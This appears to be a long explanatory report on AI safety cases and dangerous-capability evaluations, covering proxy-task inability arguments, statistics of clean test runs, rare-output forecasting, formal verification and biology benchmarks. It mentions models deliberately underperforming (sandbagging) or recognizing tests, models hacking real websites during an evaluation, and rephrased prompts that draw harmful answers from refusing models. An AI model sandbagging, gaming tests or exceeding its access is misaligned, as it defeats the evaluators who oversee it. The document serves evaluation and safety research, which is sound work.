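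Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, cite disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A model with similar access could do similar damage, and tests of stealth would not reveal this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also objects to arguing from a model's lack of stealth and awareness without proving that every route to harm requires them.

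Listing more threats may not help much with this problem, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's August 2026 report listed eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely. Mowshowitz replied that the eight would be a fair sample of all threats only if Anthropic had not prepared for those eight in particular. He also worried that Anthropic's revised threshold for novel biological weapons covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and so leaves out other ways the model could help.

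Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some threats. They ask only that the team be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at finding them. Barrett and colleagues recommend a check in which outside reviewers draw up their own list of threats and compare it with the developer's. If each list contains serious threats that the other lacks, both have probably missed others as well.

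### From the proxy task to the real one

The inference from the proxy task to the real task has a simple form:

- If the model could do the real task, it could do the proxy task.
- The model cannot do the proxy task.
- Therefore, the model cannot do the real task.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion can be false only if one of the first two statements is false. The first requires the proxy task to be a necessary part of the real task or an easier version of it. Goemans and colleagues introduce proxy tasks as tasks on which performance *correlates* with the dangerous ability, which is a weaker condition. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but some short people play very well. Goemans and colleagues also require that failing the proxy task *imply* that the threat is of no concern, and suggest supporting this with experiments and expert opinion. Such evidence can make the implication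 plausible but will rarely establish it.

Misuse complicates the argument because the attacker and the model work together. A model that can't finish a puzzle by itself may still give a person the one hint they were missing. Testing how people perform with the model's help addresses part of this problem, but volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly.

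In biology, developers have sometimes relied on the idea that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into writing. If so, a model could do well on written questions and still be little use to a novice. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute this idea and warn that assessments based on it may create a false sense of security. If they are right, a high score on a written test is more worrying than a developer's argument might suggest.

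Barrett and colleagues tried to judge how well DeepMind's test results supported its claims by asking whether those results were more likely if Gemini lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the broader claim that a safety case needs, which is that Gemini lacked the stealth that would matter in real use.

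### Attackers' efforts and later changes

The claim that a model cannot do a proxy task also needs support. Training on worked solutions can fail to reveal an ability because there were too few examples, the training went wrong, or the model could do the task by a method nobody demonstrated. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers match the attacker's effort. Modest effort may be enough if the threat model concerns novices, but a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that no tester has seen.

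They also thought 2024 models were very unlikely to underperform deliberately (sandbag). By 2026, Barrett and colleagues treated the lack of proof that Gemini had not sandbagged as a weakness in DeepMind's case.

Even a correct finding that a model is incapable can go out of date. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that keeps learning after release and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, works out steps it did not know before. More often, users build better software around an unchanged model. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case therefore includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software, and for the gains from further training with over 10% of the original computing power. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

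When a company builds its product on someone else's model, the supplier may update that model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The company could then be relying on a safety case for a model that its customers no longer use.

### How one false link defeats the case

In the village wedding cake contest, the company now claims that its model could not help a beginner win, even with the filter off. Its testers list one way to win, in which the model teaches the beginner to bake. Their proxy task is to find the mistake in a faulty recipe. They train the model on a thousand corrected recipes, and it still finds fewer mistakes than an apprentice baker. An auditor repeats the tests and gets the same result.

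A beginner then buys a plain sponge cake, which the rules allow, and asks the model to design sugar flowers for it. The judges give most of their points for appearance, and she wins. All the test results were accurate, but the conclusion was false because the testers had not thought of decoration, and testing more recipes would not have exposed the mistake.

The case could have failed even with a complete list. The model might be bad at finding mistakes in written recipes but good at diagnosing a photograph of a sunken cake. A contestant might train it on a family recipe collection that was better than anything the testers had. Or the company might add a cookbook search midway through contest week.

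An argument that a model is incapable fails if any one of its steps fails. If the argument had four independent steps, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%. A failed step leaves the claim of inability unsupported, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

### Why write down an imperfect argument

Goemans and colleagues say that their template does not guarantee safety, and they call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. They defend the template by arguing that developers who release a model because of low test scores are already making an inability argument but leaving most of the steps unstated. Once the developer writes the steps down, critics can say which one they reject, which they can't do if they see only the scores.

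The template also has a place for known objections, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, attackers may conceal their best techniques from the testers. An auditor can check whether the developer has answered each defeater or at least explained why it accepts the remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had listed several defeaters without estimating how much risk they left or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

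Critics worry that a well-organized document will make a weak argument look strong. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this concern and say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that people write only to justify a decision they have already made.

One remedy is to have someone argue the other side. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case for each AI system, to be read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not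 accompany them. That history is a reason to be cautious about the format, but an auditor still needs to look for counterarguments. Barrett and colleagues did this by trying to show that Gemini was not safe to deploy.

Feakins and colleagues also make a more basic criticism, that AI safety cases mostly infer safety from the developer's failure to find problems shortly before release. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. They want safety cases to include evidence from earlier stages too, such as what the developer did about weapons-related material in the training data.

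Excluding certain material from a model's training data would strengthen an inability argument, because it gives a reason to expect the model to fail the tests that doesn't depend on the test results. But AI developers can't completely copy aviation, where an engineer can explain from a wing's design why it will hold. A developer usually can't point to anything in a model's design that makes it unable to help with a weapon.

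### Cases that outsiders have reviewed

In 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gave outside reviewers parts of its argument that the model was not capable enough to help cause a large-scale disaster. A lack of dangerous capability matters especially for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability in either area.

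This training was expensive, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent, which included training the model on material closer to one of the main biology tests.

The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but it did not share them. METR could judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but without the thresholds it could not check whether the test scores supported the conclusion.

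Outsiders have seen more complete arguments about other risks. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from its published case. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

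Their review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person, and covered only one round of criticism. A developer that releases models every few months would have to involve its reviewers long before each release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

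### Templates written for weaker models

Clymer, Goemans, Buhl and their colleagues wrote their templates in 2024 for much weaker models. Goemans and colleagues noted that no language model had yet led to a new kind of cyberattack, and they used an apprentice's skill as their example of a worrying level. Two years later, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's models had hacked real websites in three incidents during an evaluation that accidentally gave them internet access. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of doubts about its cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer would find it hard to claim that such models are no more help than an apprentice.

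Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but poorly suited to more capable systems. They reasoned that an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Developers would then have to rely on safeguards. Anthropic switched to relying on safeguards in May 2025 for the risk of a model helping with known weapons.

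Inability arguments are still used for harder tasks. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons, or give novices enough help to develop them. The only safeguard it listed against this threat was continued monitoring of the model's capabilities. Anthropic rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. It gave a lower rating, "very low but not negligible", to the risk from known weapons, where the model was more capable but had filters and other protections.

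An argument that a model is incapable depends on tests that the model fails. Once a model gets the top score on those tests, the developer has to write harder ones or find another argument. Axios reported that by August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of a stronger internal model because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

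## What a run of clean tests can and cannot prove

Testers who find no dangerous ability may have missed one because they stopped too early or asked the wrong questions. An auditor can calculate the risk from stopping too early much more easily than the risk from asking the wrong questions.

### The rule of three

Call each attempt to get dangerous help from the model a trial, and call the trial clean if the model gives none. If the model gives dangerous help in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

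(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an auditor who runs 300 clean trials can say with 95% confidence that the model's rate of harmful responses is below 1%. The true rate might be zero, but if it were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of a clean run that long.

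A 1% success rate per attempt offers little protection if attackers can keep trying, because 1,000 attempts give them a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of any success in a million attempts below 1%, the rate has to be about 1 in 100 million. Showing that takes about 300 million clean trials, or nine and a half years of testing at one trial per second.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate | Chance of a success in a million attempts |
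|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |

A million attempts is conceivable. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, though few of those people are trying to build weapons. But the calculation assumes that one success is enough. An attacker who needs fifty correct answers in a row is less likely to succeed, so the auditor could tolerate a higher chance that any one answer is correct.

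The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and test questions often aren't. Test writers produce many of them by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for this. With 25 questions per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, a set of 520 questions carries about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean run rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

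Clean tests are strong evidence against common failures, and Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, does not conclude that they are worthless. A clean run of 520 independent questions is about 14 times as likely from a model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time as from one that gives them 1% of the time. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is hardly evidence at all.

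By Kaur's figures, a tester with 100,000 questions cannot double the odds in favor of the safer hypothesis when the rate being tested is below about 1 in 70,000. The largest of the eight public test sets in the paper has 2,100 questions. Nobody has measured how often models help with weapons, so Kaur does not claim that such help is this rare. Where it might be, Kaur wants developers to stop building bigger question sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

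### How far a negative result should move an auditor

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often a particular test draws out dangerous help, but not the probability that the model has the ability, because a test can miss an ability every time it is run. To estimate that probability, an auditor needs Bayes' rule, which combines the test result with what the auditor believed beforehand.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 300 have the dangerous ability, so that the prior probability is 30%. A test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. It catches 240 of the 300 and misses 60. The 700 harmless models all pass. Of the 760 models that pass, 60 are dangerous, or about 8%:

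0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

The auditor's estimate has fallen from 30% to 8%, which is real progress, but few people would board a plane with a risk that high. Lowering the estimate to 1% would require a test that misses only about 7 of the 300 dangerous models, a detection rate of about 98%.

The conclusion also depends on the auditor's starting belief, so auditors who agree on every fact about the test can still disagree about the model. After a clean result on the same 80% test, an auditor who began at 5% ends up at about 1%, while one who began at 70% ends up at 32%. As models get better at science and programming in general, a higher starting figure becomes reasonable, so the same clean result should reassure people less each year.

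Running the test again helps only if the new run could catch an ability that the first run missed. If each run had a separate 20% chance of missing the ability, a second clean run would cut the 8% to under 2%, and a third would cut it to about 0.3%. But tests often miss an ability for a reason that doesn't change between runs, and then more runs add no evidence. For example, the testers may never have given the model the right software tools, or the model may recognize the test and underperform on purpose.

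Kaur suggests using a positive control to check whether a test detects 98% of dangerous models. The auditor runs the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability and measures how often the test finds it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and without it nobody can tell how much evidence a clean result provides.

Even with controls, a 98% detection rate is hard to establish. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to try a test on about 150 dangerous models without a miss to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of them. There may not be 150 suitable models, and those that exist may differ from the one under audit. Researchers can create controls by hiding an ability in a model, and they have measured how often testers recover it. But an ability hidden this way may be easier or harder to find than one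 that developed naturally.

The detection rate can also fall as AI models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) explores this with a mathematical model rather than data from real systems. In one version of the model, the detection rate drops to 10% past a certain level of ability, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests. In the worse of two scenarios, testers then have a 40% chance of never noticing that the system has crossed the danger threshold.

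### Attackers do not ask questions at random

Both calculations assume that attackers' questions come from the same pool as the auditor's. But attackers choose their questions, learn from refusals and tell each other what worked. If the pools differ, a clean run sets no upper bound on how often attackers' questions succeed, unless the auditor can show how the two pools are related.

Angell and colleagues asked five fairly small open-weight models 313 harmful questions, using no tricks to get around the models' training. When they took only the single most likely answer to each question, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they collected 10,000 answers to each, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. An auditor who asked each question once would have thought the model far safer than it was.

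The researchers then asked another AI model to rephrase the questions without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million to 19%. An ordinary user might happen to use the same wording. These experiments tested whether models trained to refuse would keep refusing, not whether they could give useful information about weapons. But an auditor who removes the safeguards to test for inability has a similar problem, because a model that fails a question under one wording may answer it correctly under another.

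A rare failure is more dangerous when people can share the question that triggers it. In the village baking contest, suppose one question in a million gets useful advice on wedding cakes out of the model. Contestants who guess separately will probably all fail. But if one of them gets lucky and pins the question to the village noticeboard, the success rate for everyone who reads it rises from one in a million to nearly 100%.

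Auditors can adapt as attackers do. Kaur treats a whole campaign by a skilled tester as a single trial, however many questions it includes, because each question depends on the answers before it. But if a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as a clean run of about 4,400 fixed questions on a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Those percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign. Still, the calculation suggests that an auditor with a limited budget should spend it on better testers before more questions.

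A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough, though. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones is equally likely to fail against either kind, so its failure is no evidence that a model is safe.

### Aircraft software and the limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Civil aviation aimed for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* whether anyone could show that software was that reliable.

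They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing and an observer who has no prior opinion about it. The chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. It would have to run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

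A strong prior belief reduces the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that to be confident of a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand, an observer essentially has to believe in the million at the outset. The two researchers looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found that each kind, including a good track record, gave only modest support. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten safe products in a row. For AI models even this may be too high, because the formula assumes that the eleventh product resembles the first ten, and developers build each new model to be more capable than the last.

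Aviation regulators set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no method could confirm that software met one. Their guidance instead asked manufacturers to follow good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought this gave far less assurance than people needed. A compliance audit of an AI company has the same weakness, because it checks whether the company followed required practices and doesn't measure how risky its models are.

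Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made it possible to run far more tests, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the testing equipment could recognize a failure. They also explained that the level of reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the available evidence, and is not a fixed number for all software, as readers had commonly taken them to claim. They wanted engineers to extend that limit instead of falling back on compliance schemes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 similarly recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with statistical tests, yet highly recommends them for the most critical software.

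Aircraft software is in some ways an easier case than an AI model. Engineers can study the conditions a plane will fly in, and those conditions aren't chosen to expose bugs, as a malicious user's prompts can be. But a failed flight-control system can kill everyone aboard within minutes, while one harmful answer from an AI model is only one step towards a weapon.

One remedy in the 1993 paper applies to both. It is to design the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on the software being extremely reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protections. For AI, such protections could include filters on the model and controls on who can buy dangerous materials.

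### Forecasting rare outputs from smaller samples

Nobody can run 300 million trials on every model, so some researchers try to predict rare outputs from a few hundred or a few thousand trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that two refused questions can carry different risks. One might get a harmful answer once in 1,000 repeats and the other once in a billion. Testers who measure these probabilities can see how close each question came to getting a harmful answer.

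To make the forecast, the testers estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each question in a sample. They use the ten highest probabilities to fit a line to how the worst probability grows with sample size, then extend the line to the number of questions they expect after release. The trend is a straight line only after a change of scale. When the worst probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks toward zero by the same proportion each time the number of questions rises tenfold.

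For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of drawing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in questions, the chance for the worst of 10,000 will be about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and for the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could make this forecast without having observed a single harmful answer.

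Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using questions meant to elicit instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst question were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all these forecasts were too low. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a developer overconfident.

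An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable when deciding whether to test further, but it is less acceptable when a certificate depends on the rate being below 1 in 100 million. Most of the experiments also tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every way of giving the same information takes far more computation. The method assumes that later questions come from the same pool as the test questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, which could make the forecast far too low.

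Angell and colleagues found a way to measure the probability of a harmful answer to a single question with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect those answers, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. With this method, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

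In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion by automatically searching for a suitable alteration to the model. They worked with two small models and events they could check exactly, such as whether certain words appeared. An auditor would need access to the model's parameters to use either technique. Both techniques estimate only the risk from questions the auditor has already thought of.

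### Bounding an effect instead of disproving it

Other sciences use negative results even though they can't prove a negative. If 1,500 people take a painkiller and none has a serious reaction, doctors can't say that the drug never causes one, but they can say with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than 1 in 500 patients. Physicists who search for a particle and don't find it publish an upper limit on how often it could be produced. Both fields report a negative result with a number, so other people can decide whether that number is small enough.

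Kaur points to medicine as a model for AI. Regulators once took the absence of visible harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. They responded by requiring trials large enough to support the claims based on them, with plans fixed in advance.

Medical researchers use equivalence testing to show that a difference is too small to matter. Before collecting data, they state the smallest difference that would be important. They then claim equivalence only if every plausible value of the difference is smaller than that.

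Before testing an AI model, an auditor might decide that a rise of less than 5 percentage points in beginners' success on a stand-in task would not matter. A large trial finds a rise of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +4. The whole interval is below 5, so the trial supports a claim of no material uplift on that task. A small trial also finds a rise of 1 point, but with an interval from −10 to +12. Under the usual method, researchers would report "no significant difference" in both cases. Under equivalence testing, the small trial is inconclusive, because the model might have raised success by as much as 12 points. Trials with people are often too small to give a narrow interval.

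Equivalence testing does not determine where the auditor should set the margin. If beginners without the model succeed once in 10,000 tries, a rise of only 5 percentage points makes success about 500 times as likely. A developer also has an incentive to choose a wide margin, especially after seeing the results. Kaur therefore wants testers to fix the smallest effect they aim to detect before they begin, and to include it in every report of a clean test.

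Kaur also argues that the evidence required should depend on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want a clean run long enough to shift the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 questions if the choice is between a harm rate of 1% and half that rate, and about 92,000 if it is between a rate of 1 in 10,000 and half that.

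### What a proof about software can cover

Formal verification lets programmers avoid sampling altogether. They write down precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. A second program checks the proof line by line. This work has traditionally been slow and expensive, but Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would make it much cheaper. Language models make mistakes when they write proofs, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

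Programmers can prove that some software never crashes. To prove that a model never gives dangerous help, they would first have to define "dangerous help" precisely enough for a computer to check. "The program never reads beyond the end of this list" is that precise, but *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states that properties such as harmfulness "have no complete formal specification".

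Researchers avoid this problem by choosing an automatic judge, such as a program that rates text for toxicity, and proving claims about its output. BEAVER explores a model's possible replies to a question, starting with the most likely, and separately adds up the probabilities of the replies the judge accepts and those it rejects. The unexplored replies count as uncertain, so the true probability of an acceptable reply, as rated by the judge, lies between two proven bounds.

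On one test of toxicity, BEAVER certified the model Qwen3-4B as safe on 142 of 300 questions. "Safe" meant at least a 90% chance of an acceptable reply, which is far too lenient for questions about weapons. The replies were also at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while instructions for a complicated task could run to thousands. Longer replies are much harder to certify because the number of possible replies grows so quickly with length. Yang and colleagues calculate that even the small GPT-2 has about 10^47 possible replies of just ten tokens.

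The related method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves only that the probability of a harmful reply is at least some amount, so it can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. *C-SafeGen* (2026) instead certifies an upper limit on the risk from a model with safeguards. But that limit holds only at a stated level of confidence, so calling it "certified" could mislead people who expect a proof about every input.

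Even with longer replies and better judges, tests of a model's text would not fully show what people could do with it. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about all software, noting that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. Whether a paragraph helps somebody build a weapon depends on that person's skills, equipment and persistence, none of which appear in the model's parameters.

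Formal verification is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. Programmers could try to prove that every chat passes through a filter before the user sees a reply, or that only approved accounts can turn the filter off. If Anthropic had required such a proof for all its chats, including contractors', the attempt should have exposed the eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters. The proof would not have shown whether the filters could recognize a dangerous question.

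## Tests that try to draw out a model's full capability

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would have passed. This depends on which tasks the testers choose and on how hard they work to get the model's best performance. In biology, useful tasks are running out, because leading models now pass most of the public tests that developers used to rely on. When a model fails a newer test, it may have refused to answer, lacked a tool or recognized the test.

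### From question sets to agent tasks

Most evaluations begin with questions that a computer can mark. In the simplest format, the model picks one of four answers, so random guessing scores 25% on average. A model can beat that score by exploiting the habits of people who write tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a widely used set of questions on knowledge related to biological weapons.

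Each question in newer sets lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. With k statements there are 2^k possible selections, so random guesses rarely succeed. They are right 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 with ten. But a model that judges nine out of ten statements correctly gets no credit for the question, even though its answer might still help someone.

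For some harder questions, the model writes a free-form answer and graders compare it with a rubric, a list of what experts think a good answer must contain. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test, World-Class Biology, which has 96 questions on research problems. PhD-level biologists averaged below 14% on it. Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI introduced in November 2026, scored 37.9%. Three AI models graded the answers by majority vote, which is much cheaper than paying experts. But the 13 models tested included versions of all three graders, so they were partly grading their own answers.

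Agent tasks come closest to real work. The model gets a computer, some software and a goal, and works through as many steps as the limits allow. Reflection AI gave each model ten DNA design problems and up to two and a half hours per attempt, and a program checked the results. One of the models, Beam, succeeded in 23 of its 28 completed attempts. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They also used "cyber ranges", imitation networks that take a sequence of steps to get through.

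Testers can usually run fewer tasks when the tasks are more realistic. A model that fails all ten problems in a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 26% on problems of that kind. The number of attempts also affects the results. On another of Reflection AI's ten-problem tasks, Beam averaged 28% across its attempts but 52% when only its best attempt at each problem counted. An attacker who can recognize a good answer will keep the best one, so an auditor who reports only the average may understate the danger.

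### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this kind in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio introduced in 2025. Each question describes a lab experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test makers wanted to test the practical knowledge that researchers pass on in lab meetings and hallway conversations, because ordinary exam questions miss it.

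The test makers recruited virologists who averaged nearly six years of research experience, and 68 of them together contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The test makers then dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous, and every technique in the test is a standard one with beneficial uses, so the test is a proxy task for weapons work.

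To set a baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions from their own specialties, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), when researchers collect expert scores on biology tests in this format, the experts get 15 to 30 minutes per question and can use any resource except language models and colleagues. In a real laboratory, a virologist who is stuck would normally ask a colleague.

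The experts' low score has several possible explanations. SecureBio points out that each official answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, which an individual specialist may not share, while a model has been trained on the scattered writings of hundreds. The strict marking also lowers everyone's score. Some of the official answers may be wrong, since SecureBio found a few that the AI models' answers consistently contradicted.

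OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94% of the experts, got 43.8% in the first round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.6%, at the 81st percentile of the experts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 33.6%, at the 75th. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024, about a year before the test existed.

Scores have since risen. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, gives 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, against the same expert score of 22.1%. Reflection AI used the 107 text-only questions from a later version of the test, on which experts scored 21.1%. Beam scored 52% and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because one includes questions with images. Anyone can now download a model that scores more than twice as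 high as experts on the text questions.

One objection to relying heavily on these scores is that a person needs considerable expertise even to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to run into the problems the test covers.

### What a passed test can no longer show

Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A test stops providing evidence that a model lacks a capability earlier, as soon as the model reaches the pass mark. The Virology Capabilities Test still has plenty of room above 57%, so researchers can use it to show that one model is better than another, but not as evidence that a leading model knows less than a virologist.

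Passing a proxy task does not prove that a model can do the real one. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) therefore calls a poor score a good sign and a high score "highly ambiguous". As developers ran out of tests that their models failed, they began to say that they "cannot rule out" dangerous help from those models.

Ho and Berg examined the practices of eight developers in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common public sets, all but the Virology Capabilities Test were largely saturated. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, reports that several models match or beat experts on the biology questions in two popular sets.

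By November 2026, the problem had spread to open-weight models. Reflection AI's results on four of SecureBio's tests show how far they have passed the experts:

| Test | Questions used | Expert reference score | Beam | Best of 13 open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
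| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Except in virology, the reference score that SecureBio reports is slightly above the experts' median or average. All 13 models beat the reference score on the test about human pathogens, and the weakest scored 48.3%.

Testers can write harder questions, but they need experts to supply the answers. SecureBio has begun to ask how to measure progress on subjects where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. An agent task avoids part of this problem if a program can check the result. The DNA design problems can be checked this way, but three of the 13 models already succeed at them in every attempt.

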